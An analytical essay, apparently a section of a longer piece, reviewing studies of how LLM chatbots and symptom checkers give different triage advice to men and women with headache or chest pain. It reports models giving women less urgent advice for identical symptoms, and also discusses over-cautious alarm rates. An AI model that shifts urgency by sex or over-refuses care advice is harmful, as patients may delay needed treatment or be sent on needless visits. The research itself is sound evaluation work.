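A chatbot has no explicit threshold that an outsider can inspect, but researchers can see what it advises. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Every prompt described two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull.

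Wong changed only the last sentence, which gave the patient's age (25, 38 or 65) and sex. A seventh version gave the age as 38 and omitted the sex. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 trials. Each time, the model had to name a diagnosis, rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

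| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, all three models recommended the emergency room far more often for men than for women. The abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for each difference, but the paper's results put Gemini's at 0.011, which is weaker but still significant by Wong's standard. At 38, the gap persisted for Gemini and disappeared for Claude, while GPT's was too small to rule out chance. At 65, no model showed a gap. When the prompt didn't state the patient's sex, Claude and GPT always chose the emergency room, and Gemini did so in 17% of trials.

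Wong attributes the gap to "diagnostic substitution". The models more often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, and more often raised the possibility of a tumour or other mass in men. IIH is five to nine times more common in women and mostly affects those of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics, although it can cause permanent loss of sight. Gemini diagnosed IIH in every trial with a woman of 25 or 38, but in only 27% of trials with a man of 38. GPT mentioned a mass or tumour in a third of its answers for 25-year-old men and in none for women of that age. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in both sexes but gave women less urgent advice.

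The gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare, which fits this explanation well, but other details fit less well. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers for the younger women but never advised them to go to the emergency room, so raising the possibility of a tumour was not enough to change its advice. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of trials with 38-year-old women, yet advised them all to go. Wong did not vary the diagnosis separately from the patient's sex, so it is an inference that the diagnosis caused the advice.

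Wong also sets out the study's limits. It used a single set of symptoms, so it does not show how these models would respond to chest pain. It tested cheaper models of the kind that companies build into products, not flagship models, and used only one setting for the randomness of their answers. The models could not ask questions before answering, which may have given age and sex more influence than they would have in a conversation. The three choices were crude, and many answers recommending a doctor's appointment called for a prompt or urgent one. With 30 trials per version, the study could have missed smaller differences.

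Wong did not compare the answers with those of clinicians, and acknowledges that the study cannot establish whether the men's or the women's referral rate was closer to correct. This is in tension with the paper's conclusion that the women's advice was clinically inappropriate. The gap in referral rates shows inconsistency, and perhaps too little caution towards women, but some of it could be due to too much caution towards men.

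Take an invented example in which, among every million young adults of each sex, a mass causes these symptoms in 10 men and 10 women, while idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) causes them in 10 men and 70 women. A mass then accounts for half of the men's cases but only an eighth of the women's, so a model would be right to give a woman a lower probability of a mass. But if IIH also needs prompt care because it threatens her sight, she is no less likely than a man to have a condition that needs prompt care. The tool should add up the probabilities of all the dangerous causes and allow for how quickly each one needs treatment.

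Heart symptoms are a harder case because a panic attack does not require emergency care, so a woman whose symptoms are more likely to come from panic is less likely to need it. Wong recommends separating urgency from diagnosis altogether, which would discard that information. A narrower change, basing urgency on the probability of a dangerous cause even when another cause is more likely, would be enough for the woman at 10%. Tests of chatbots on chest pain have given mixed results. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that some models were markedly under-cautious towards women. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of sex across a range of conditions, though its margins of error were wide.

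### What over-caution costs

If 1,000 people each have a 1% risk of a heart attack, sending them all in finds 10 heart attacks and causes 990 needless visits. With H at 49 times C, finding those 10 is worth 490 needless visits, about half the number it causes. Under the formula, all 1,000 would be told to stay at home, including the 10. Any tool that advises some people to stay at home will sometimes give that advice to someone having a heart attack, and a developer who refuses to accept this has to send everyone in.

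Some visits are worthwhile even when the patient isn't having a heart attack. *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* (Manten, Hummel and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,802 people who contacted a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain. Among the women with follow-up data, 5.4% had acute coronary syndrome, but 12.8% died or had an urgent condition, heart-related or not, within six weeks.

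According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, fewer than 10% of the 8 to 10 million people who visit American emergency departments with chest pain each year have acute coronary syndrome, and the visits cost $10 billion to $13 billion in total. That is roughly $1,000 to $1,600 a visit. If a needless visit costs as much as the average one, 49 needless visits to find one more case would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. This may well be worth it for a heart attack, but the same staff and beds could treat other patients.

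Self-directed tools can add to this load quickly because so many people use them. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that people completed 661,987 sessions on the NHS's online triage service in April 2024. The service recommended an ambulance in 10% of them and emergency treatment in another 11%. Moving one more session in every 100 into these categories would produce about 6,600 extra recommendations a month. The effect on hospitals would be smaller if people ignored the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews four studies of rule-based tools with real patients. In the one that measured users' intentions, 60% of those who received over-cautious advice intended to follow it. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* cites some studies in which the NHS 111 telephone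 service seemed to increase the use of urgent care and others in which it prevented emergency visits.

People who go to hospital with chest pain often have further tests that are unlikely to help them. *Risk stratification and role for additional diagnostic testing* examined patients with acute chest pain and normal troponin. It classed 86% of them as low risk, and only 0.4% of these had a major cardiac event within 30 days, yet doctors commonly ordered more tests. Scans can expose patients to radiation, and an ambiguous result can lead to a risky invasive procedure.

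The evidence that false alarms cause anxiety is weaker than one might expect. In *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023), stroke survivors wore a watch that warned of an irregular heart rhythm. Ten of the 15 people who received an alert did not have atrial fibrillation. Over two weeks, those ten reported a decline in their physical health and confidence in managing symptoms, compared with people who had no alert, but no significant change in anxiety. Ten people are too few to rule out an effect on anxiety, and the comparison did not adjust for other differences between the groups. False alerts can also affect other patients. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* points out that clinics have a limited number of heart monitors, and that checking watch alerts may tie up monitors that other patients need more.

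AI models can also be over-cautious. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a clinician and several models tried to identify six dangerous conditions, including heart attack and sepsis, from hospital records. The clinician found 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's alarms were correct. Three general-purpose models found 70% to 85% of the cases, but only 25% to 28% of their alarms were correct. The clinician and two of the models worked on smaller samples, so the comparison is rough. If a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, three false alarms for every correct one are not excessive on average.

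### Caution in human triage

Human triage does not always give women less urgent advice than men. The Dutch protocol that Manten and colleagues studied has no question about the patient's sex. Acute coronary syndrome was less common in the women than in the men (5.4% versus 8.5%), but the service sent ambulances to similar shares of both, about 31% of the women and 34% of the men. Among patients with the condition, it sent ambulances to 83% of the women and 66% of the men, a difference that could be due to chance. Manten and colleagues concluded that triage was probably too cautious for women.

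That conclusion depends on the records being accurate. Patients the service did not refer may never have had the tests that would reveal a heart attack, and the researchers had no outcomes for 18% of the group. The conclusion also assumes that the level of caution was right for men. Both sexes were above 2% on average, so by that threshold one could equally argue that men received too few ambulances.

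The same service can be too cautious with some patients and not cautious enough with others. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* cites a regional evaluation in which the Dutch protocol had a false-positive rate of 83% and underestimated the urgency for 27% of patients with a life-threatening condition. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information, such as a set of questions that better distinguishes urgent from non-urgent cases.

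Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, show the trade-off in 98,946 calls to NHS 111. A call handler without medical training assessed each caller with an algorithm, and a clinician then reassessed them. When the algorithm recommended care within two hours, 21% of callers went to an emergency department within a day, compared with 46% when a clinician recommended it. This comparison favours the clinicians, because callers heard their advice last and may have stayed at home because of it. The algorithm did better with the sickest patients. Among callers whom emergency staff later judged to need very urgent or immediate care, the algorithm had recommended care within an hour for 53%, and the clinicians for 23%.

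### Whether the values differ by sex, and who should set them

The formula gives men and women the same threshold only if H and C are the same for both. H could be higher for women, because some studies find higher mortality from STEMI among them and because of the GRACE finding on who gains most from early invasive treatment. It could also be lower, because a stent would help in a smaller share of their heart attacks. The evidence does not support a precise figure for either sex.

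H could also be lower for women because hospitals treat them less well. Suppose that prompt, proper care makes H 49 times C, but women receive less of it and their H is only 35 times C. Their threshold would rise from 2% to about 2.8%, and a tool would advise a woman at 2.5% to stay at home because the hospital would do less for her. The lower H would accurately reflect her expected benefit, but it would make unequal treatment a reason for unequal referral. A developer can avoid this by setting H according to what proper care achieves. Some women would then make visits that help them less than the tool assumes, but hospitals have no chance to treat them properly if they stay at home.

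C, the burden of a needless visit, probably varies more between individuals than between the sexes. It is higher for someone who has no insurance, lives far from a hospital or has nobody to look after the children. It also differs between the patient and the health service. In Britain the taxpayer bears most of the expense, so a user might reasonably want a lower threshold for seeking care than the NHS would choose.

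Doctors disagree about how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable for each case of acute coronary syndrome found. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) put this question to 313 Dutch GPs in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*. Three-quarters set a maximum of 50 or fewer. If the limit applies to the least risky patients they refer, a maximum of 50 means referring patients whose probability of the syndrome is about 2% or higher. The most common answer was 10 to 25, which implies a threshold between about 4% and 9%. Most of the GPs also wanted to miss no more than 1% of cases in patients without typical symptoms. Harskamp and colleagues thought that GPs relying on judgement alone could achieve this only by referring almost everyone.

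A later study shows how such a limit might help in choosing a threshold. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* tested a points system for chest pain in urgent primary care. With a threshold of 4 points, the HEART-GP score would have led to 29 more referrals and three fewer missed cardiac events. That is about 10 additional referrals for each extra case found, well within the limit of 50.

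Other interests also affect the threshold. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* notes that missed acute coronary syndrome is a leading reason for lawsuits against emergency doctors, which gives them a reason to test more than patients need. A company that makes a triage tool may fear the same lawsuits, or may want to show a health service that the tool reduces visits. In a design like Babylon's, the penalty for over-caution serves as C, and whoever sets its size in effect decides how many missed heart attacks are acceptable.

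Harskamp and colleagues argue that science cannot determine the acceptable ratio of unnecessary referrals to missed cases, and that people outside medicine should take part in the discussion. They did not involve patients in their own survey because they considered patients' views irrelevant to a study of GPs' attitudes. Leaving out patients' views on the ratio is harder to justify for a tool that people use without a doctor, because the users suffer the missed heart attacks and make many of the needless visits.

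## What tests of symptom checkers and chatbots have found

How a tool works determines whether a lower probability leads to less urgent advice, so researchers have to test the products themselves. In March 2026, Khan and Paasche-Orlow tested three symptom checkers: Ada, which asks follow-up questions; Isabel, which takes typed symptoms and returns a ranked list; and Docus, which uses a language model to write its answers. They wrote four cases and entered each one twice, once for a man called John and once for a woman called Jane, both in their forties. Two cases described acute coronary syndrome, one with chest pressure and one without. The others described a panic attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

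The table shows where each checker placed a heart attack (for Docus, acute coronary syndrome) in three of the cases.

| Case | Checker | John | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, with chest pressure | Isabel | 1st | 3rd |
| | Docus | High probability | High probability |
| | Ada | 1st, 5 in 10 | 1st, 4 in 10 |
| Heart, without chest pressure | Isabel | 3rd | 1st |
| | Docus | High probability | Moderate probability |
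| | Ada | 3rd, 6 in 100 | 5th, 3 in 100 |
| Panic attack | Isabel | 5th | 7th |
| | Docus | 2nd, moderate | 3rd, moderate to low |
| | Ada | Not in the top four | Not in the top four |

The tools placed the heart condition lower for Jane than for John in six of these nine comparisons and higher in one. But two of the six are from the panic case, where placing heart attack lower is arguably the better answer. In the pulmonary embolism case, Isabel gave both patients the same top two diagnoses. Docus put the embolism first for Jane and second for John, while Ada put the embolism first for John and a heart attack first for Jane.

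Some of the differences between John's and Jane's results are smaller than they first appear. In the chest-pressure case, Ada gave Jane a lower probability of heart attack but a slightly higher probability of unstable angina (10%, against 8% for John). Together, these make the probability of acute coronary syndrome 58% for John and 50% for Jane. Isabel's one result in Jane's favour is also less clear than it looks, because its top diagnosis for John was a torn coronary artery, which can cause a heart attack. This is an odd first choice for a man, since the condition mostly affects women. Isabel's list for Jane in the chest-pressure case included pelvic organ prolapse, which is unrelated to chest pressure. Such errors seem more likely to come from a poor model than from one that matches the epidemiology.

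Advice differed between John and Jane less often than ranking did. Isabel gives no advice on urgency beyond the order of its list. In the case without chest pressure, Ada's top diagnosis for both patients was hyperventilation, labelled as needing urgent care. Heart attack had the stronger emergency care label but appeared lower on the list, and lower for Jane than for John. Risks of 3 in 100 and 6 in 100 both exceed the 2% threshold for emergency care, so either patient would get under-cautious advice by following only the top label.

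Docus was the only checker whose advice clearly differed in urgency. In the same case, it advised John that immediate medical attention was crucial and Jane that prompt medical evaluation was important. Its explanations also contradicted each other. John's said that the syndrome can cause "atypical symptoms such as jaw and back pain, especially in males", while Jane's said that it can present "atypically, especially in women". Docus thus gave each patient's sex as a reason to suspect a heart problem, but rated the risk as high for John and moderate for Jane.

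John's explanation conflicts with the medical literature, but Jane's probability may still have been right, since a woman in her forties may well have a lower risk than a man with the same symptoms. The explanations show that a user could not have checked the estimate by reading the reasons given with it. Khan and Paasche-Orlow note that a language model's written justification for an answer is not a reliable guide to how it reached that answer.

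Khan and Paasche-Orlow treat their results as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of a systematic pattern. They ran each case only once per patient and always entered John first, so some of the differences could be random or due to the order. Ada's follow-up questions also led to slightly different records from the same opening text. In the panic case, Ada recorded chest pain for Jane but only tense chest muscles for John.

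### Symptom checkers on real heart attacks

John and Jane are fictional, so they have no actual diagnosis. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, used the records of 100 consecutive heart attack patients treated at a specialist heart centre in 2020. They entered each patient's symptoms and background into eight free symptom checkers, seven of which gave advice on urgency. On average, those seven recommended urgent treatment for 83% of the patients, with a range from 55% to 91%.

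The checkers were much worse at naming the disease. On average they listed heart attack first in 48% of cases, and the weakest checker did so in only 6%. Many patients got the right advice from a checker that listed something else as the most likely cause. A tool that recommends action even when the probability of disease is low should behave like this, and judging these checkers only by how they ranked diagnoses would have made them seem more dangerous than they were.

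Symptoms made a larger difference than sex. The table shows the average share of patients for whom the checkers recommended urgent treatment.

| Symptoms | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 89% (65 patients) | 87% (19 patients) |
| Atypical | 61% (11 patients) | 34% (5 patients) |
| All | 85% (76 patients) | 76% (24 patients) |

For both sexes combined, the figures were 88% for typical symptoms and 53% for atypical ones. The study's abstract gives 84% for typical symptoms, but this does not fit the overall average of 83%. The 84% figure appears to be the share of typical cases in which heart attack was among the top five diagnoses.

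The 34% for women with atypical symptoms is the most alarming figure in the study, but also the least reliable, because it is based on only five women. Seven checkers gave each of them advice, and 12 of the 35 pieces of advice were urgent. Two checkers gave none of the women urgent advice. Wallace and colleagues report a significant difference between these women and those with typical symptoms, but their statistical test compared averages across checkers. It shows that the checkers tended to fail these five women, and gives little idea of how they would do with other women who have atypical symptoms.

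The large majority of patients had typical symptoms, and among them men and women received almost equally urgent advice. The overall gap of about eight percentage points between the sexes was not statistically significant. Age may explain some of it, because the women were eight years older on average and the checkers did badly with very old patients. No checker listed heart attack among its top five diagnoses for anyone aged 90 or over.

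The men and women in the study had different symptoms, so it cannot show whether any checker would have changed its advice if only a patient's sex had been different. Every patient had had a heart attack, so a checker that sent every user to hospital would have scored 100%. The patients could not have included women whose heart attacks doctors missed, and 97 of the 100 had STEMI, the type that doctors find easiest to recognise on a heart tracing.

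*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* also used real patients, from an emergency department, and tested two versions of ChatGPT alongside the two symptom checkers. Judged against physicians' assessments of how urgent each of the 37 cases was, the advice was unsafe in 14% of cases for Ada, 19% for WebMD, 41% for ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% for ChatGPT 4.0. Thirty-seven patients are too few for a useful comparison of the sexes. The rate of unsafe advice from ChatGPT fell by almost half from one version to the next, so the figures for any one language model may not hold for later versions.

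### Language models and urgency

*EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026, tested language models on a much larger scale. It turned records from a Boston emergency department into 9,346 pairs of short case notes, each with the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The two notes in a pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Acting as triage nurses, five models gave every patient a level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

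| Model | Pairs in which the level changed | Times the woman got the less urgent level, for each time the man did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 |

The middle column is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because models of this kind also react to details that should not matter. When the researchers replaced a patient's first name with another typical of the same sex and race, DeepSeek changed its level in 9.9% of cases, not far below the 12.0% when they changed both name and sex. The direction of these changes is more informative than their number. Those that followed a change of name alone favoured neither sex, but those that followed a change of sex alone went against women about 1.6 times as often as against men.

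On that measure, two of the five models disadvantaged women. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 showed no clear direction, since their margins of error include an even split. Nemotron-3-Super leaned slightly against men, but it changed its level so often that its inconsistency is the bigger problem.

The disadvantage was greatest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.1 to 1. Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. These ratios don't show how often the level changed. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of eight kinds of complaint, which would make about 1,170 chest-pain pairs. If they achieved that, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of the pairs and the man in about 1%, and gave both the same level in the rest. Even an 8% rate would affect many people if a busy service used the model.

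A calibration check in *EQUITRIAGE* shows how hard it is to interpret such a gap. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same level, the shares of women and men the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. By that standard the levels were well calibrated for both sexes, even though the model tended to favour the man when everything else was equal. Women with the same recorded signs may need admission slightly less often, or the hospital's doctors may have admitted too few women and the model may have reproduced that pattern. The check may also have been too coarse to reveal a problem. Changes against women outnumbered changes against men by only about 4% of all pairs, and the check combined chest pain with every other complaint.

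Age affected the results too. Gemini did not disadvantage women under 45, but among patients aged 65 and over it gave the less urgent level to the woman about twice as often as it gave it to the man. Wong found the reverse with headaches, where the gap disappeared at 65. Results for one age or set of symptoms therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

*EQUITRIAGE* is only indirect evidence about tools that people use on their own. Its models were given nurse-measured vital signs, which most people at home cannot supply, and they sorted patients who had already reached a hospital. A small change in triage level might make those patients wait longer, while an equivalent change in advice to someone at home could mean that they don't go to the hospital at all.

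### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026, and researchers tested it within days. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's sex, race and other details, which produced 960 replies. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of urgency for each case.

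The patient's sex had no significant effect on the advice. The clearest comparison comes from cases with a single right answer in which the patient needed emergency care or a doctor within 48 hours. In those cases, the advice was under-cautious in 16 of 112 replies for men and 19 of 112 for women, according to the study's supplementary tables. Given the margin of error, the odds of under-cautious advice for women could be anywhere from about half to seven and a half times the odds for men, so the result is compatible with either no bias or a serious one.

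The most discussed finding, that ChatGPT Health was under-cautious in 52% of emergencies, has little bearing on heart disease because it comes from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In four textbook emergencies, including a torn aorta with sudden severe chest pain, the product advised every patient to go to hospital. None of the cases was a heart attack. The closest was new chest pain on exertion, for which the physicians wanted the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 32 replies to that case, half of them for women, recommended care at least that urgent.

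The advice did change when the message mentioned that family or friends had played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13% of replies to messages with this detail, compared with 3% of replies to messages without it. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. If people are more likely to tell a woman than a man that chest pain is only stress, a tool that ignored sex could still give women less urgent advice, because women would repeat to the tool what they had heard. Paired-profile tests would miss this effect because they change the patient's sex and keep every other word the same.

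*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 models failed about 60% of 96 questions, and that all of them struggled with questions in which an earlier answer had missed the urgency. But Gruber and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The models answered 72% of the experts' original 345 questions correctly. The benchmark also had no matching questions about men, so a poor result on it is not in itself evidence of a gap between the sexes.

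### Where language models rank heart disease

Other researchers have looked at the order of possible diagnoses rather than the advice. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) made male and female versions of 50 consecutive hospital notes from patients with cardiovascular disease. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses a hundred times per version, and compared its lists with the patient's discharge diagnosis.

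In 39 of the 50 cases, the patient's sex made no significant difference to where GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o ranked it lower for women in 8 cases and lower for men in the other 3, which all involved blood clots. If GPT-4o favoured neither sex, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

The differences also varied greatly in size:

| Correct diagnosis | Average place for men | Average place for women |
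|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the main artery) | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| STEMI | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| NSTEMI | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.03 | 3.06 |

The first difference could matter, because a doctor or patient might stop reading before the ninth item. The last is too small to matter, but with a hundred runs of each version, even a trivial difference can reach statistical significance, and the study's abstract still lists coronary artery disease among the key conditions that GPT-4o diagnosed less accurately in women. GPT-4o had a different problem with the NSTEMI case, which it handled badly in both sexes. An average position above 10 on a ten-item list is possible only if many of the lists left the diagnosis out.

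A test like this can make even a good model look biased, because all the patients had cardiovascular disease. In the first invented example, a perfectly calibrated model gave men with certain symptoms a 25% probability of acute coronary syndrome and women 14%. That model would look less accurate for women if it were tested only on people with the condition, and less accurate for men if it were tested only on people without it. Krieger and colleagues therefore cannot distinguish bias against women from a correct allowance for base rates.

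Their second experiment offers some evidence that the model's associations went beyond base rates. When they asked GPT-4o to invent patients with a heart attack, 93% of the patients were men, compared with about 61% in American data. GPT-4, an older model, made 90% of its heart failure patients men, though men and women have the condition about equally often. The heart attack result could arise without a wrong estimate of frequency, because a writer who knew that 61% of heart attack patients were men, and who always described the more common kind of patient, would describe only men. That explanation works less well for heart failure, where neither sex is clearly more common.

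Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, found the same association between men and heart disease in four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 50 cases that did not state the patient's sex, and in which it should not affect the diagnosis, then made the models guess it. All four models labelled every heart patient male and every psychiatric patient female, though the cases covered 44 specialties, so only a few can have concerned the heart. When the models were allowed to decline, GPT-4o-mini always declined and the others usually did.

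In a further experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. How much of this difference was due to sex is unclear, because language models vary their answers from run to run and the study's methods include no comparison between two sets of answers for the same sex. Some of it was certainly random variation. When the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between GPT-4o-mini's male and female lists fell from 76% to 50% for the same patients. A different list of diagnoses also would not necessarily lead to different advice.

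### Anxiety and other psychiatric diagnoses

In the Babylon case, the software suggested panic or depression for the woman's symptoms, and some of these studies looked for the same pattern. Krieger and colleagues checked how high GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder in the 11 cases where the patient's sex had affected the accuracy of its diagnosis. GPT-4o ranked it significantly higher for women in four of them. The largest difference was in a case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, where anxiety ranked between sixth and seventh on average for the woman and about eighth for the man. Krieger and colleagues did not report the same check for the other 39 cases, so four in 11 may not be typical.

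Two small studies of older models added a psychiatric diagnosis to the patient's history. In *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* (2024), Achtari, Salihu and colleagues described five pairs of patients to GPT-4. Each pair was a man and a woman with the same kind of chest pain and, according to European guidelines, almost the same probability of narrowed coronary arteries. The women were about 13 years older than the men to make the probabilities match. Asked which patient was at higher risk, GPT-4 chose the woman all five times and gave her age as the reason. Achtari and colleagues then gave both patients in each pair the same psychiatric condition, one of five at a time, and GPT-4 chose the man in 14 of 25 comparisons.

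Neither answer was right, because the two patients were at nearly equal risk and the question did not offer that option. But giving both patients the same diagnosis made GPT-4 less likely to pick the woman, although a shared diagnosis should not have affected the comparison. The evidence is thin, since all 25 comparisons reused the same five pairs and the researchers asked each question only once.

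The second study, Chan and Kwek's *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* (2025), found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether men or women were at higher risk, with and without six further factors. Only depression and smoking changed its answer. Without depression, it said men were at higher risk. With depression, it called the risks equal, so the psychiatric diagnosis raised its estimate of women's risk relative to men's instead of lowering it. Chan and Kwek asked each question three times, but they set the model's randomness to zero, so the repeats add little.

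It is therefore unclear how an earlier diagnosis of anxiety affects a chatbot's advice. The question needs a much better answer now that several health assistants can read users' medical records. If women with heart symptoms are more likely than men to have "anxiety" in those records, a chatbot that treated the label as a reason for less concern would more often give women advice that was not cautious enough, even if it applied the label in the same way to both sexes.

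### Which of two different answers is wrong

As with Wong's headache cases, different advice for a man and a woman with identical symptoms shows only that a tool's advice depends on sex. Researchers need an independent standard to find out which answer is wrong, and the studies used different standards.

| Study | Same case for both sexes? | Standard for the right answer | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
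| Khan and Paasche-Orlow | Yes | None beyond the case as written | Mostly ranking |
| Wallace and colleagues | No | Confirmed heart attacks | Ranking and urgency |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Yes | Levels set by nurses | Urgency |
| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | Yes | Physicians' judgement | Urgency |
| Krieger and colleagues | Yes | Confirmed diagnoses | Ranking |
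| Tsintsiper and colleagues | Yes | None | Ranking |

No study in the table combined male and female versions of the same case, a confirmed diagnosis and a measure of urgency. Wallace and colleagues came closest to having the last two, but their study included only 24 women. The standards in *EQUITRIAGE* and the ChatGPT Health test also depend on clinicians, who may take women's symptoms less seriously. If a nurse underrated the urgency of a woman's chest pain and the model did the same, the model would be scored as correct. Comparing a model's ratings of the male and female versions avoids this problem because it needs no reference level, but without one it cannot show which rating is wrong.

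In a paired test, a confirmed diagnosis applies only to the original patient. When Krieger and colleagues changed a man with a heart attack into a woman, they knew the man's diagnosis, but the woman was hypothetical. The notes of 50 patients cannot show how many real women with her symptoms would have had a heart attack.

The results also differ in direction. DeepSeek and Gemini rated chest pain as less urgent in women than in men. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear direction across all complaints, and the ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect. Isabel ranked heart attack lower for Jane in one heart case and higher in the other. The evidence therefore supports the third premise for some tools and some symptoms, but not for health software in general. The language models in these studies all predate summer 2026, so the results for particular products may no longer hold.

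Sometimes the probabilities alone show that a tool's advice is wrong. Ada put the chance of a heart attack in the chest-pressure case at 5 in 10 for John and 4 in 10 for Jane. Both figures are so far above 2% that no reasonable dispute about base rates would justify telling either of them to stay home, and a tool that told Jane to do so would be under-cautious. Jane's figure in the case without chest pressure was 3 in 100, which is much closer to 2%, so the right advice could depend on how many women's heart attacks the underlying data had missed.

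## Whether the advice can feed back into later data

Advice that is not cautious enough does harm only if someone follows it (the fourth premise), and it affects later models only if it changes whom doctors test and diagnose (the fifth). Evidence on the fourth premise is patchy, and much of it concerns what people say they will do.

### How often people follow the advice

A systematic review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, found only two studies that reported whether users followed the advice or intended to. One asked 192 users of a Dutch web tool what they intended to do. Only 35 answered a later survey, and 20 of them (57%) had followed the tool's advice. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports that 57% to 67.5% of users followed the advice, depending on the study. People who used the NHS's online triage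 service followed its advice less often than people who telephoned (67.5% against 88%).

People seem readier to accept reassurance than alarm. These averages hide that difference, which matters for heart disease. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker. Users could choose a questionnaire or a chatbot, and the same program determined the advice for both.

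| Advice | Questionnaire users who meant to follow it | Chatbot users who meant to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 62% | 85% |
| Go to the emergency room | 11% | 24% |
| Call an ambulance | 5% | 12% |

The study comes from Infermedica, which makes Symptomate. Only 6% of questionnaire users and 31% of chatbot users answered the question about their plans. Someone leaving for hospital is unlikely to stop for a survey, so the figures for emergency advice are probably too low.

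Hospital records avoid that problem. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* linked NHS 111 telephone calls to the callers' later use of NHS services. Of the callers advised to look after themselves, 83% used no other service and 5% went to an emergency department. Of those advised to go to an emergency department, only 42% went, and 34% used no service. The records did not include the advice for two-thirds of the calls.

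If these rates held for women having heart attacks, changing the advice from "go to hospital" to "look after yourself" would reduce hospital attendance from 42 in 100 to 5 in 100. The true effect is probably smaller, because callers who received self-care advice mostly had milder symptoms and might have stayed at home anyway, and because a woman whose pain gets worse may ignore the advice.

One Dutch survey fits the pattern less well. *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* questioned 4,456 people who had used an app for a current problem. According to the scoping review, 75% of those advised to see their own GP during office hours meant to do so, but only 56% of those advised to wait and see meant to wait. Men were slightly more likely than women to say they would follow the advice.

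None of these studies measured whether reassurance delays care for heart symptoms. The nearest evidence comes from Marecka and colleagues, who cite an Australian health system and a Portuguese insurer whose tools directed about half of the users who had planned an emergency visit to less urgent care. They present this as a benefit, and for most of those users it probably was. But the tools can presumably also change the plans of some people who do need a hospital.

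### From advice to records and back

If a model gave women a lower risk, fewer women would have tests. Doctors would then record less disease in women, and the developer would retrain the model on those records. The gap between the sexes could grow, persist or shrink, depending on how strongly testing responds to the predicted risk and on what happens to the cases doctors miss.

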